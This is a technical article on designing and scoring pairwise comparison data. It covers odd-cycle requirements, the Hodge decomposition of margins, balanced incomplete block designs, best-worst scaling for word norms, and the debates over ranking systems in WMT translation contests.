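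### Rating both responses in each pair

Suppose that the judge instead gives each response in the pair its own rating. Each pair now supplies two numbers, and their sum contains information that the forced choice lacks. Leaving out pair-specific effects for the moment,

v_ij + v_ji = h_i + h_j, where h_i = m + a_i + b_i.

If the comparison graph is connected, the differences between ratings give the gaps in a − b. If the sums also give every h, the gap in own value between two responses is half the total of their gaps in h and in a − b.

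The shape of the graph determines whether the sums give every h. For example, three responses that have all met might have sums of 9 for responses 1 and 2, 8 for 1 and 3, and 7 for 2 and 3. Adding the first two sums and subtracting the third gives 2h_1 = 10, so h_1 is 5, h_2 is 4 and h_3 is 3. In a ring of four responses, 1 meets 2, 2 meets 3, 3 meets 4 and 4 meets 1. Adding one point to h_1 and h_3 and subtracting one from h_2 and h_4 leaves all four sums unchanged, so the ratings can't determine the values.

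The triangle works because it has an odd number of links. In general, determining h for every response in a connected graph requires at least one odd cycle, meaning a closed path with an odd number of pairs. The cycle determines h for the responses on it, and the other values follow along the paths leading from it. Without an odd cycle, the responses split into two groups, and every labelled pair has one response from each. Raising h throughout one group and lowering it by the same amount in the other then changes none of the sums.

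A fixed-baseline design has no cycles, because every pair consists of the baseline and one other response. Ratings still allow a fair comparison among the other responses, since each is rated beside the same partner and gets the same spillover. They don't allow a fair comparison with the baseline, which is never paired with itself. Suppose the baseline gets a 4 in every pair and its partners always get a 5. The baseline may be one point worse than the others, or it may be just as good but have a spillover onto them that is one point higher than theirs onto it.

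The same problem affects a common test of new chatbots, in which every pair has one answer from the new version and one from the old. Even if judges rate both answers, collecting more answers won't separate the average quality gap between the versions from the gap in their spillovers. A simple remedy is to include some pairs with two answers from the same version. If the graph is already connected, one such pair is enough in principle to create an odd cycle.

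Psychologists also use designs with this shape. The *Social Relations Model Encyclopedia* describes block designs, in which researchers divide a group into subgroups and people rate only members of other subgroups. With two subgroups there is no odd cycle, but with three there are triangles. The ten-response ring from earlier also has no odd cycle, because its only cycle has ten links. A ring of nine or eleven responses would have one. Gill and Swartz say that incomplete designs cause no difficulty in their Bayesian analysis, which combines the ratings with prior assumptions about how much the effects vary. That is true of the computation, but without an odd cycle, those prior assumptions determine how the gap between the two camps is divided into own value and spillover.

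Like connectedness, passing the odd-cycle test is only a minimum requirement. If a large graph has a single triangle, any pair-specific effect in that triangle directly shifts the estimated gap between own value and spillover. A round robin bases the estimate on many triangles, so pair-specific effects can average out. A lenient judge also adds the same amount to both ratings in a pair, which cancels in their difference but counts twice in their sum. Rating both responses therefore works best when each judge rates many pairs, or when a developer assigns many judges to pairs at random.

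Rating all the responses on one screen cannot replace showing them in separate pairs. If spillovers are additive, the gaps between the ratings depend only on a − b, as with ranked sets.

### Scores as row averages

Most preference data consist of forced choices, so a − b is the best available score. In a balanced round robin, where every pair has the same number of labels, it is simple to state how much the pair-specific effects distort this score.

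Let d_ij be the margin of i over j. It could be a difference in ratings, the log-odds of a win, or the win rate minus the loss rate. The least-squares scores are those that minimise the sum of (d_ij − s_i + s_j)² over all pairs. Setting the derivative with respect to s_i to zero gives

Σ_j [d_ij − (s_i − s_j)] = 0.

The term in square brackets is the remainder, the part of the margin that the scores don't explain. Each response's remainders therefore sum to zero. If the scores are also centred to sum to zero, the equation rearranges to s_i = (1/n) Σ_j d_ij. A response's score is then its total margin divided by the number of responses, which is the average of its row in the table of margins when the empty diagonal cell counts as zero.

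Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) derive this result in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* and note that it is the Borda count from voting theory. When the margin is win rate minus loss rate, the row average ranks responses by their average win rate. The Bradley–Terry fit has a similar property, but its remainders sum to zero on the scale of win rates. In the earlier example with equal numbers of labels, A won 4.6 percentage points more often than predicted against B and 4.6 points less often against C.

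The four responses above have these margins:

| Pair | Margin | Difference in scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 over 3 | −1 | −1.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 over 4 | −1 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 over 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 over 4 | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| 3 over 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Response 1 has a total margin of −3 and so a score of −0.75, which matches its a − b in the earlier table. Its remainders are 0.5, 0.25 and −0.75, which sum to zero.

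It would be a mistake to read the zero sum as proof that pair-specific effects are harmless. The sum is zero because of how the fit works. If a response happens to do unusually well against most of the pool, that advantage becomes part of its score. What the round robin guarantees is that every partner counts equally. In other designs the remainders still sum to zero for each response, but only over the partners it met, and the scores change with the choice of partners. Here are the scores that the same margins give under a round robin and under each possible fixed baseline:

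| Pairs labelled | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| All against response 1 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All against response 2 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| All against response 3 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| All against response 4 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Response 3 comes first when response 4 is the baseline, and response 4 comes last when response 3 is the baseline. Two of the baselines leave three responses tied. Each fixed-baseline design fits its own three margins perfectly, so the fit doesn't reveal that the ranking depends on the baseline. Each response's round-robin score is exactly the average of its four fixed-baseline scores, and in this sense a round robin averages out the partner's influence.

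### The Hodge decomposition

The remainders also contain information about where a single score per response fails. Jiang and colleagues analyse them with the Hodge decomposition, a tool from geometry that also has uses in the study of fluids and electromagnetism. It splits any set of margins on a comparison graph into three parts:

- a part that differences in scores explain
- a part made of inconsistent triangles, which they call the curl
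- a part made of longer cycles, which they call harmonic, and which is consistent on every triangle in the graph.

The parts are orthogonal, so their squares add up to the squares of the original margins.

In currency markets, the first part accounts for all of the margins. A trader who changes dollars to yen to euros and back to dollars should end up with the original amount, so if the margin between two currencies is the logarithm of their exchange rate, the margins around the triangle should add up to zero. Jiang and colleagues checked the rates among seven currencies and found that the margins did add up to zero, up to computer rounding error.

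The four responses are less consistent. The margins from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 back to 1 are −1, 1 and 1, which sum to 1 instead of 0. The triangle 1-2-4 also sums to 1, and the other two triangles each sum to 2. The squared margins sum to 9, of which the scores explain 6.5. The remaining 2.5, or 28%, comes entirely from inconsistency within triangles. A round robin never has a separate long-cycle part, because every longer cycle breaks up into triangles whose pairs all have labels.

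Suppose that judges label only the ring 1-2-3-4-1, and the margins around it are −1, 1, 2 and 1, with a total of 3. The graph has no triangles, so all of the inconsistency is in the long-cycle part. Least squares spreads it evenly, leaving a remainder of 0.75 on each link, and the scores explain the rest of each margin. If judges then label the pair 1–3 as well, the ring splits into two triangles with totals of 1 and 2, and the inconsistency moves to the triangle part, even though the judges' preferences haven't changed. A graph needs at least five responses to show both kinds of inconsistency, for example the original ring plus a fifth response labelled against 1 and 2.

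According to Jiang and colleagues, the distinction affects how far one can trust a ranking. They suggest that if most of the inconsistency is in triangles, the order of closely ranked items is doubtful but the order of items far apart is probably sound. A large long-cycle part casts doubt on the whole ranking. They tried the method on Netflix ratings of six films. The largest inconsistencies, relative to the gap in scores, involved *Witness* and *October Sky*, and the order of those two films changed with the scoring method. Their overall measure of inconsistency, the squared remainders divided by the squared margins, was 0.30 for the best method. However, they report 1.15 for another method, and a least-squares fit with matching weights can't exceed 1 on that definition, so I would not rely on the exact figures.

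Chance errors in the labels also create cycles, so some remainder is inevitable. If every margin has an independent error of the same size, the share of the noise that ends up in the remainder is the number of independent cycles divided by the number of labelled pairs. That is three out of six for the four responses, and 36 out of 45 for a round robin of ten. Repeated labels on the same pairs can be used to estimate the noise, and only the remainder beyond what that noise would produce is evidence against a single score per response.

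An excess can have several causes. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a language model's inconsistent choices may reflect a mixture of several coherent orderings, just as the combined votes of three consistent voters can form a cycle. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) builds the decomposition into the Bradley–Terry model by adding a cyclic component to the usual difference in scores.

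A simpler check is to count circular triads. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues did this in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) for language models that judged which homeless households or emergency patients should come first. They used the coefficient of consistency, which is 1 when there are no circular triads and 0 when there are as many as possible. Llama was the most consistent by this measure, but Qwen's rankings agreed best from one run to the next, so a judge with few circular triads doesn't necessarily give a stable ranking.

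The count also doesn't reflect the size of the margins. The four responses above have no circular triads (every result agrees with the ranking 2 > 3 > 4 > 1), so their coefficient is a perfect 1, even though the scores leave 28% of the squared margins unexplained.

Triangles are also a poor guide to inconsistency in sparse designs. Pokharel and colleagues show how to estimate the coefficient using only the triples whose three pairs all have labels, when each pair has the same independent chance of getting one. With 1,000 responses and a 0.4% chance per pair, judges would label about 2,000 pairs. The graph would have roughly 1,000 independent cycles but only about 11 triangles, so nearly all the evidence of inconsistency would be in longer cycles.

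## Word norms from balanced incomplete blocks

Judges cover more pairs in less time if each screen shows several items at once. Agricultural statisticians worked out how to group the items long before reward models existed. They wanted to compare many treatments using blocks, which are small groups of similar units such as twin calves or neighbouring strips of a field, but a block was often too small to hold every treatment. In preference labelling, a block is one screen seen by one judge. Psychologists and computational linguists use blocks of words to collect word norms, which are scores for qualities such as how pleasant or how concrete a word is.

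### Thirteen items on thirteen screens

A balanced incomplete block design places t items in b blocks of k items each, with k smaller than t. Every item appears in r blocks, and every pair of items appears together in λ blocks. The numbers must satisfy two identities:

bk = tr and λ(t − 1) = r(k − 1).

Both sides of the first identity count the places on all the screens. Both sides of the second count one item's pairings with other items across its screens. The item appears on r screens with k − 1 other items on each, and it shares a screen with each of the t − 1 other items λ times.

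The textbook chapter *Incomplete-Block Designs* builds a design for 13 items in 13 blocks of four. It arranges the numbers 1 to 9 in a three-by-three square, splits them into groups of three in four different ways, and adds a different new item to the groups from each split.

| Threes taken from | Blocks |
|---|---|
| Rows, plus item 10 | 1-2-3-10, 4-5-6-10, 7-8-9-10 |
| Columns, plus item 11 | 1-4-7-11, 2-5-8-11, 3-6-9-11 |
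| Diagonals in one direction, plus item 12 | 1-6-8-12, 2-4-9-12, 3-5-7-12 |
| Diagonals in the other direction, plus item 13 | 1-5-9-13, 2-6-7-13, 3-4-8-13 |
| The four new items | 10-11-12-13 |

Each item appears four times and each pair appears together once, so the identities become 13 × 4 = 13 × 4 and 1 × 12 = 4 × 3. Thirteen screens cover all 78 pairs.

Balance makes it easy to adjust for the strength of an item's companions. Suppose judges rate all four items on each screen. Subtracting the screen's average from each rating removes the judge's leniency, but it also penalises an item with strong companions, because they raise the average. In this design, every item meets each of the other 12 exactly once, so every item's average after the subtraction is 13/16 of its true distance from the overall mean, and multiplying by 16/13 recovers that distance.

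Without balance, some comparisons are more precise than others. If judges see only the rows and columns of the nine-item square, the variance of the estimated difference is 25% higher for two items that never shared a screen than for two that did.

When each block has two items and every pair is shown once, the balanced design is a round robin. The Bradley–Terry model comes from the tradition of incomplete block designs. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* gives the title of the model's 1952 paper as *The rank analysis of incomplete block designs*, with paired comparisons as its first part.

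Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recommends balance when all the comparisons matter equally, but requires only a connected design. In one of his examples, tasters made 372 comparisons among four versions of a product, and two of the versions were never compared with each other. Because the five labelled pairs among four items leave two independent cycles, Bradley's test of the model has two degrees of freedom. The test statistic was 2.02, almost exactly the average expected from chance alone.

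Balanced designs exist only for certain combinations of item count, items per screen and number of screens. If a researcher adds a fourteenth item and keeps four to a screen, a balanced design needs at least 91 screens.

### Choosing the best and the worst

In best-worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere developed in 1991, judges choose only the best and worst items on a screen instead of rating or ranking them all. If a judge picks A as the best of A, B, C and D, and D as the worst, then A beats the other three, and B and C both beat D. These two choices settle five of the six pairs, all but B against C. On the 13 screens above, 26 choices would settle 65 of the 78 pairs.

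With k items on a screen, the two choices settle 2k − 3 pairs, so six items settle nine of 15. Adding items settles more pairs but a smaller share of the total. *Taboo language across the globe*, which used the method to score offensive words, cites later work that favours six items per screen.

The pairs settled by one screen can never contradict each other, just like pairs read off a full ranking. Results from different screens can, because the blocks overlap. Of the 66 independent cycles among the 78 pairs, 39 lie within single screens, so only the 27 that run through several screens test the scores.

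The simplest score is the share of an item's appearances in which judges chose it as the best, minus the share in which they chose it as the worst. It runs from −1 to 1.

### Sentiment words

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best-worst scaling with ordinary ratings. Crowdworkers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English terms were. About half the terms were single words, and the rest were short phrases such as "nothing wrong". For the ratings, 20 people placed each term on a scale from −4 to 4. For best-worst scaling, a program drew 6,414 random sets of four terms, with each term appearing in eight sets, and ten people judged each set. Both methods used about 64,000 annotations, counting each person's rating of a term or judgment of a set as one annotation.

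To measure reliability, they split the annotations at random into two halves, scored the terms from each half and correlated the two rankings. The average correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many annotations. The gap between the methods was much wider for positive phrases containing a negative word, with correlations of 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. When workers rated a term a second time, they gave a different answer 37% of the time.

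In *Best-Worst Scaling vs. Rating Scale Annotation*, Mohammad and Kiritchenko explain why they did not simply measure agreement between annotators. Annotators should disagree about how to order two nearly equal terms, and that disagreement gives the terms similar scores.

The 70% saving depends on counting each screen as one annotation. For N terms, reaching a reliability of 0.95 took 3N screens or 10N ratings. The screens required 6N choices, 40% fewer than the number of ratings, and showed 12N terms, slightly more than the 10N that raters had to read. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not compare the time or effort per annotation, so it is unclear how much labour the method saved.

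Their measure of reliability has another weakness. Both halves of the data contain the same randomly drawn sets of four, so if a term happened to draw weak companions, both halves overrate it, which raises the correlation instead of lowering it. The two methods' scores did correlate at 0.93 across all terms, which suggests that the random choice of companions did not distort the overall order much.

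### Luck with companions

A balanced design was not feasible for 3,207 terms, which form 5.1 million pairs. Showing every pair even once would take more than 850,000 sets of four. The 6,414 random sets could cover at most 0.75% of the pairs, and each term appeared with no more than 24 of the other 3,206.

A word's best-minus-worst count then depends on which other words are drawn with it. The word "fine" scores +1 as the best of four when it appears with "awful", "grim" and "vile", but −1 as the worst when it appears with "superb", "joyful" and "delightful", even if the judge's view of it is the same both times.

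If judges never make mistakes, a word exactly in the middle of a large vocabulary has a one in eight chance of being the best in a random set of four, and the same chance of being the worst. Its average score is 0, but over eight sets the score has a standard deviation of 0.18. A word that beats 62% of the vocabulary would average about 0.18, so ordinary luck in which words share its sets can make a middling word look clearly above average. New sets reduce this variation, whereas asking more judges about the same eight doesn't. The effect is smaller with real judges, who make mistakes.

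Even a balanced design does not remove this luck completely, because balance determines which items each item appears with, but not how they are grouped into screens. In the 13-item design, the seventh-best item appears with six better items and six worse ones. If the better items fill two of its screens and the worse ones fill the other two, its score is 0. If three better items share one screen and the other three appear one on each of the remaining screens, its score is −0.25.

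Better scoring rules take the strength of the companions into account. Hollis (2018), in *Scoring best-worst data in unbalanced many-item designs*, developed rules that can handle thousands of items. One adapts the Elo system from chess, treating the five settled pairs on a screen as five matches. Every word starts with 1,000 points. When a word with R points beats a companion with Q points, it gains

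30 × (1 − P), where P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Q − R)/400)),

and the companion loses the same amount. P is the win probability from the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. A word with 1,000 points gains 15 for beating an equal, about 23 for beating a companion with 1,200 points, and about 7 for beating one with 800. "Fine" therefore gains little from a screen of gloomy words. The order of the matches affects the result, so analysts usually run them in many random orders and average the scores.

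In simulations and in experiments with real judgements, Hollis's new rules consistently outperformed earlier ones. The rules' relative performance depended on how noisy the judgements were, how the true values were distributed and how the sets were composed. Elo scoring still treats the five pairs as independent evidence, although they share errors, as the pairs in a full ranking do.

With a balanced design, the correction makes almost no difference. bwsTools' *Calculating Aggregate Scores*, a guide to software for best-worst data, uses real choices about which of 13 political issues matter most. Each issue appeared 1,400 times, and the totals imply four issues per screen, as in the design above. Scores computed directly from the counts correlated with Elo scores at 0.9995. A balanced design for 150 items would be too much for any one participant, according to the guide, which offers Elo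 scoring as an alternative.

*Adding volition to word processing* later used an unbalanced design to score 80,000 English words and expressions for how useful they are to know, with six on each screen. Each item appeared 18 times in total, so it appeared with at most 90 others. The researchers collected the data in three batches and scored them with another of Hollis's rules, value learning, which updates a word's score after every win or loss. Scores from different batches correlated at only 0.57, which implies a reliability of 0.80 for the three together.

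### A test against reading speed

Testing scores against an outside measure avoids the problem of shared companions, because the chance selection of companions would weaken the correlation with that measure. A later comparison on 1,040 English words used the time people take to recognise each word. Best-worst scores for the age at which people learn a word explained 44% of the variation in these times, while direct estimates of that age explained 35%. For pleasantness, best-worst scores and ratings predicted recognition times about equally well, though ratings did slightly better with 16 annotations per word.

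The oddest result was for arousal, meaning how exciting or agitating a word is. Best-worst scores had a correlation of 0.16 with recognition times, compared with 0.04 for ratings, though the advantage disappeared after controlling for word length, frequency and other features. Applying tournament scoring to the old ratings did not improve them, so how judges were asked probably mattered more than how their answers were scored. One explanation is that "arousal" means different things for a weapon and a kiss, and seeing four words together steers judges towards a meaning that fits them all. If so, the other words shown changed what the judges were measuring in a way that was useful in this case.

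Ratings may also work better with a finer scale. *Baby Bear* (2024) used an iterated form of best-worst scaling as its standard and found that a simple slider produced closely matching rankings at lower cost.

### Partial round robins from plant breeding

Much of the reduction in screens from best-worst scaling comes from leaving pairs out. *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* contrasts the 1,225 screens needed to show every pair of 50 faces with 50 best-worst screens. If each shows four faces, those 50 screens settle at most 250 pairs. A researcher who shows two items at a time can also leave pairs out, and plant breeders have a systematic way to do it.

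Breeders often want to know which inbred lines make good parents. A diallel cross is a round robin that mates every line with every other. In 1961, Oscar Kempthorne and Robert Curnow described the partial diallel cross, in which each of n lines is crossed with the same number s of others. This takes ns/2 crosses instead of n(n − 1)/2. Pairing each of the 3,207 sentiment terms with ten others would take 16,035 pairs.

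*Driving Sustainable Popcorn Breeding for Drought Tolerance in Brazil* uses their analysis. Leaving out the terms for water supply, the model for the yield of a cross is

Y_ij = μ + g_i + g_j + s_ij + e_ij,

where μ is the overall mean and e_ij is the error. The value g_i is line i's general combining ability, and s_ij is the specific combining ability of the two lines together. *Griffing's Methods Comparison for General and Specific Combining Ability in Cucumber* describes general ability as a line's average performance across its crosses, measured from the mean of all crosses. Specific ability is how far a particular cross departs from what its parents' general abilities predict.

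General ability corresponds to a per-response score, and specific ability to a pair-specific effect. But a cross depends on the sum of two general abilities, whereas a preference depends on the difference between two scores. The graph of a partial diallel therefore needs an odd cycle, while the graph of a preference design only has to be connected. The sums of ratings in the round-robin groups needed an odd cycle for the same reason.

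Kempthorne had already studied designs of this shape for blocks of two with Zoellner, in *Incomplete Block Designs With Blocks of Two Plots* (1954). They arranged the treatments in a circle and paired each one with others at fixed distances. With seven treatments, number 1 is paired with 2, 3, 6 and 7, number 2 with 3, 4, 7 and 1, and so on. This uses 14 of the 21 possible pairs and leaves eight independent cycles, compared with 15 in the full round robin. They give its efficiency factor, a measure of precision per observation, as 0.542, compared with 0.583 for the round robin. Two thirds of the labels therefore provide 62% of the precision, so precision per label falls only slightly.

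Specific effects are a stronger reason to give each response many partners. If they are independent and have variance σ², they add roughly σ²/s to the variance of the score of a response with s partners. Repeating a pair reduces the noise in that pair's result but not its specific effect. With 40 labels per response, specific effects add about σ²/4 if the labels are split across four partners, but only about σ²/20 if they are split across 20.

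### What a striking companion does to a screen

In Bradley's experience, the Bradley–Terry model usually fits food and consumer tests well. When it fits poorly, one item often has a characteristic that the others lack, and this may affect comparisons involving that item. When four items are shown on one screen, that item can also affect comparisons among the other three.

Suppose one of 13 stain-removal answers warns that hot water ruins wool. Judges who have read the warning may mark down only those answers beside it that don't mention wool, which can reverse the order of two of them. If the warning made all three answers beside it look equally worse, their order would stay the same. In the 13-screen design, this answer appears on four screens, so it can affect the 12 pairs it belongs to and 12 more pairs among its companions, or 24 of the 78 pairs. In a round robin with two answers per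 screen, it would directly affect only its own 12. Larger blocks let an answer affect more companion pairs per screen. With five translations per screen, as in some machine-translation contests, there are six such pairs instead of three.

Balance can't correct this, because each of those companion pairs appears together only once, on a screen that includes the warning about wool. A second set of 13 screens with the answers randomly renumbered would give most pairs new companions, so the developer could check whether their order holds. Showing all 715 possible sets of four would show every pair with 55 different sets of companions.

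## Machine-translation contests with randomly drawn partners

The studies of word norms drew each word's partners at random from a pool of thousands, so most pairs never appeared together. Machine-translation contests also drew each system's partners at random, but from a pool of one or two dozen, and most pairs appeared together dozens of times. The random choice of partners should therefore affect a system's score much less. Researchers still argued about this effect for several years, and the best-known contest changed its scoring method as a result.

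The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), held annually since 2006 and now a conference, runs a contest in which teams submit systems that translate the same test sentences and human judges compare the results. Here the response being scored is a whole system, and its partners are the other systems whose translations appear on the same screen.

### Five translations on a screen

In the 2010 contest, each judge saw a sentence, a human translation of it (the reference) and the outputs of five randomly drawn systems. The judge ranked the five from best to worst and could declare ties. Each screen, or block, gave ten pairwise labels. A system's official score was the share of its pairwise comparisons that it won or tied.

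*A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011) examined these data more closely, mainly for translation from English to Czech. That task had 18 entries and 1,395 blocks, which gave 13,538 labels, or about 88 for each of the 153 possible pairs. The design was therefore close to a round robin, except that chance decided how often each pair was compared. A related 2011 contest at IWSLT, a workshop on spoken-language translation, removed that element of chance by showing judges two outputs at a time and covering every pair of systems.

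Chance also decided how often each system appeared. The average English–Czech entry was in 388 blocks, and the actual numbers ran from about 350 to 420. Bojar and colleagues noticed that systems with more appearances tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.558. The other language pairs showed a weaker pattern, and one showed the reverse:

| Translation | Entries | Blocks | Reference won or tied | Correlation of score with number of blocks | Correlation of score with share of blocks containing the reference |
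|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 18 | 1,395 | 95.9% | −0.558 | −0.145 |
| English–Spanish | 17 | 519 | 93.5% | −0.434 | −0.411 |
| Czech–English | 13 | 543 | 97.6% | −0.290 | −0.041 |
| Spanish–English | 15 | 1,140 | 98.9% | −0.240 | 0.341 |
| English–French | 20 | 801 | 91.7% | −0.227 | 0.164 |
| English–German | 19 | 1,407 | 97.6% | −0.161 | −0.433 |
| French–English | 25 | 837 | 98.1% | −0.024 | 0.098 |
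| German–English | 26 | 1,050 | 96.5% | 0.146 | 0.088 |

Bojar and colleagues were not sure how to explain this. They suggest that the causation may be reversed, with bad systems collecting more judgements because they are bad. Judges could skip a task before ranking anything, and some may have preferred screens with an obviously bad translation, which are easier to rank. In English–Spanish, the faint pattern came from two outliers, which were the worst systems and among the most often judged.

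The evidence that judges skipped screens in this way is weak. Purely random draws would give the English–Czech block counts a standard deviation of about 17, which matches the spread Bojar and colleagues found. Chance would also produce at least one correlation as strong as −0.558 among eight language pairs about 15% of the time. If judges did skip screens, the draws of partners were also no longer random, and the other systems on the screens they kept would meet bad partners too often and win too easily.

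### The reference and the near-copies

The organisers also entered the reference translation in the pool as another system, to detect judges who were clicking at random. It was as likely as any other entry to appear in a block. In English–Czech it won or tied 95.9% of its comparisons and won 90.5% outright, while the best machine system won or tied 70.4%. A system that was paired with the reference more often by chance would therefore lose more often than an equally good system.

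Chance variation in how often a system is compared with the reference changes the score of CU-Bojar, an English–Czech system, by about 0.3 percentage points. CU-Bojar won or tied 65.6% of all its labels but only 13% of those against the reference, which implies about 69% against the other systems. With 17 possible partners, the reference should account for about 5.9% of a system's labels, and chance typically moves that share by about half a percentage point. The resulting change in score could reverse the order of the two English–Czech systems that scored 62.2% and 62.1%, but probably not of systems much further apart.

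The correlations in the last column of the table are therefore a poor measure of the harm. In English–German, the share of a system's blocks that contained the reference varied between about 19% and 26%. By the same arithmetic, that variation could shift scores by about one point, but the scores were tens of points apart. The correlation of −0.433 must be mostly coincidence, because weaker systems happened to draw the reference more often. Bojar and colleagues still advised the organisers to sample the reference less often than the other entries, and from 2012 the organisers left it out.

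Meeting similar systems had a larger effect, raising a system's score because the official measure rewarded ties. *Models of Translation Competitions* (Hopkins and May, 2013) illustrates the problem with two equally good systems, A and B. Each wins a third of their comparisons and they tie in the remaining third, so both score 2/3. If B's team enters an identical copy of B, the two copies always tie with each other, so B's expected score rises to 5/6 while A's stays at 2/3.

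Bojar and colleagues recommended ignoring ties and dividing wins by wins plus losses. CU-Bojar beat a commercial system, PC Translator, by 65.6% to 62.1% when ties counted as wins, but lost by 45.0% to 49.4% when only outright wins counted. With ties ignored, CU-Bojar scored 56.7% and PC Translator 56.6%.

Bojar and colleagues also found that individual rankings were noisy. When two systems produced the same Czech sentence, one judge ranked one second and the other fifth. When the same judge ranked the pair again, they came fifth and fourth. Agreement between judges fell sharply as sentences got longer, so the researchers recommended putting fewer translations on a screen, at least for long sentences.

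### The dispute over unlucky draws

Lopez (2012), in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, argued that the new score had the same flaw as the old one. Even without the reference, some systems are much better than others, and a system could suffer by meeting the best ones too often or benefit by meeting the worst. Lopez gives an example with four systems in which A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats D:

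| System | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| B | 0 of 3 | – | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 40% |
| C | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | – | 2 of 2 | 50% |
| D | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 | – | 0% |

C finishes above B, although B beats C every time, because B met A three times and C met D twice.

Lopez proposed using only the direct results between each pair of systems and choosing the ranking that contradicts them least, with each contradiction weighted by the winner's margin in labels. Across 25 tasks from 2010 and 2011, the contradictions in these rankings totalled 396 labels, compared with 1,140 for the official score and 979 for the score that Bojar and colleagues recommended. The lower total is expected, since Lopez's method chooses the ranking that minimises it.

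More than half the tasks also contained cycles among the direct results, which Lopez saw as a serious inconsistency in the data. But when a task has many systems, each direct result rests on few labels. The 2010 French–English task had 25 entries and about 28 labels per pair, so chance alone could reverse many close results and create cycles.

Hopkins and May replied that Lopez's worry was reasonable but its importance depended on the data. Uneven draws do harm only if there are so few labels, or the sampling is so biased, that systems face noticeably different opponents, and Lopez had not checked whether they did. In one case Lopez examined, the system that beat every rival head to head came only third in the official ranking. Hopkins and May fitted their own model to those data and concluded that the top three systems were so close that any order among them was essentially arbitrary.

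They suggested judging a method of analysis by how well it predicts unseen labels. One group of simple methods scored each system on its own wins, ties and losses, regardless of its opponents. Their preferred model gave each system an ability and adjusted for the opponent, much as the Bradley–Terry model does. This model predicted best on the 2010 and 2011 data, which included the reference. On the 2012 data, without the reference, the better of the simple methods did about as well.

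This result supports removing the reference if the organisers use simple win shares, but it does not measure the harm from unlucky draws. One of the simple methods predicts a comparison by averaging one system's win rate with the other's loss rate. In the English–Czech data, the reference won 90.5% of its labels and CU-Bojar lost 34.4%, so this method would give the reference a 62% chance of beating CU-Bojar, but the reference won 87% of those comparisons. The prediction would be just as wrong in a perfect round robin, where no system has an unlucky draw.

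### Averaging over opponents

A direct test already existed. Koehn (2012), in *Simulating Human Judgment in Machine Translation Evaluation Campaigns*, simulated contests in which the true ranking was known and compared three ways of recovering it. One was Lopez's method, and another was the share of wins without ties. The third corrects for uneven draws by computing a system's win rate against each opponent separately and then taking the average:

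score(i) = 1/(n − 1) × Σ_j [wins of i over j ÷ (wins of i over j + wins of j over i)].

Here n is the number of systems, and the sum runs over all opponents. (Koehn divides by n, which doesn't change the ranking.) The score estimates a system's average win rate, with every opponent weighted equally however often the two systems met. In Lopez's example, B now scores 67% and C scores 33%, so they are in the right order. Averaging also keeps comparisons with the reference from distorting the ranking, since the reference has the same weight in every system's score.

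Koehn simulated 15 systems with true qualities spread evenly between 0 and 10. The quality of each translation varied around its system's average, and the program drew five systems per screen, as WMT did. With 10,000 labels, the plain share of wins ordered 13.2% of system pairs wrongly, compared with 13.1% for averaging over opponents and 17.6% for Lopez's method. With 50,000 labels, the first two methods each ordered 6.4% of pairs wrongly.

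Unlucky draws had almost no effect in the simulation. Almost all the errors came from having too few labels to separate close systems, and Lopez's method was worse because it used only the direct results, which are noisier. But Koehn's simulated draws were truly random, and the pool had no entry as dominant as the reference. The simulation also left out pair-specific effects. If judges skip screens, or organisers sample some pairs more than others, averaging over opponents could matter much more.

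WMT introduced the averaged score in 2012 as one of several competing rankings and based its official results on it in 2013. The score protects against uneven draws and has little downside when the draws are even. However, it gives an opponent met only a few times the same weight as one met a hundred times, so it becomes noisy if some pairs have very few labels.

A contest needs far fewer labels to predict comparisons well than to tell the closest systems apart. Hopkins and May found that their predictions hardly improved after about 1,000 labels. Most comparisons are between clearly different systems, so rough scores predict them well. Koehn estimated that with 15 systems like those in the simulation, it takes about 12,000 labels to find a statistically significant difference between half of the pairs, and about 350,000 for 90% of them.

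### TrueSkill and the choice of close matches

When pairs are drawn at random, most labels go to pairs whose order is already clear. Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2014), in *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tried to avoid this with TrueSkill, a rating method from Microsoft's Xbox Live gaming service. TrueSkill adjusts for the strength of each opponent and can choose the next pair to compare.

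TrueSkill keeps an estimate of each system's ability and a variance that measures how uncertain the estimate is. When a new label arrives, the method computes how surprising it is, given the gap between the two systems' estimates and the uncertainty about both. Like the Elo scoring used for words, it then raises the winner's estimate and lowers the loser's, by more if the result is an upset. If we ignore ties and the gap equals one unit of the combined uncertainty, a win for the weaker system changes the estimates about five times as much as a win for the stronger one.

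The change is also proportional to each system's own variance. If a new entry has twice its opponent's standard deviation, its score moves four times as far, whereas Elo changes both scores by the same amount. After a tie, the scores of two systems that were far apart move closer together. Every label also reduces both variances, so later labels have less effect. TrueSkill gives more weight to recent results because players of games improve. Sakaguchi and colleagues suppressed this feature, since a translation system does not change during the contest.

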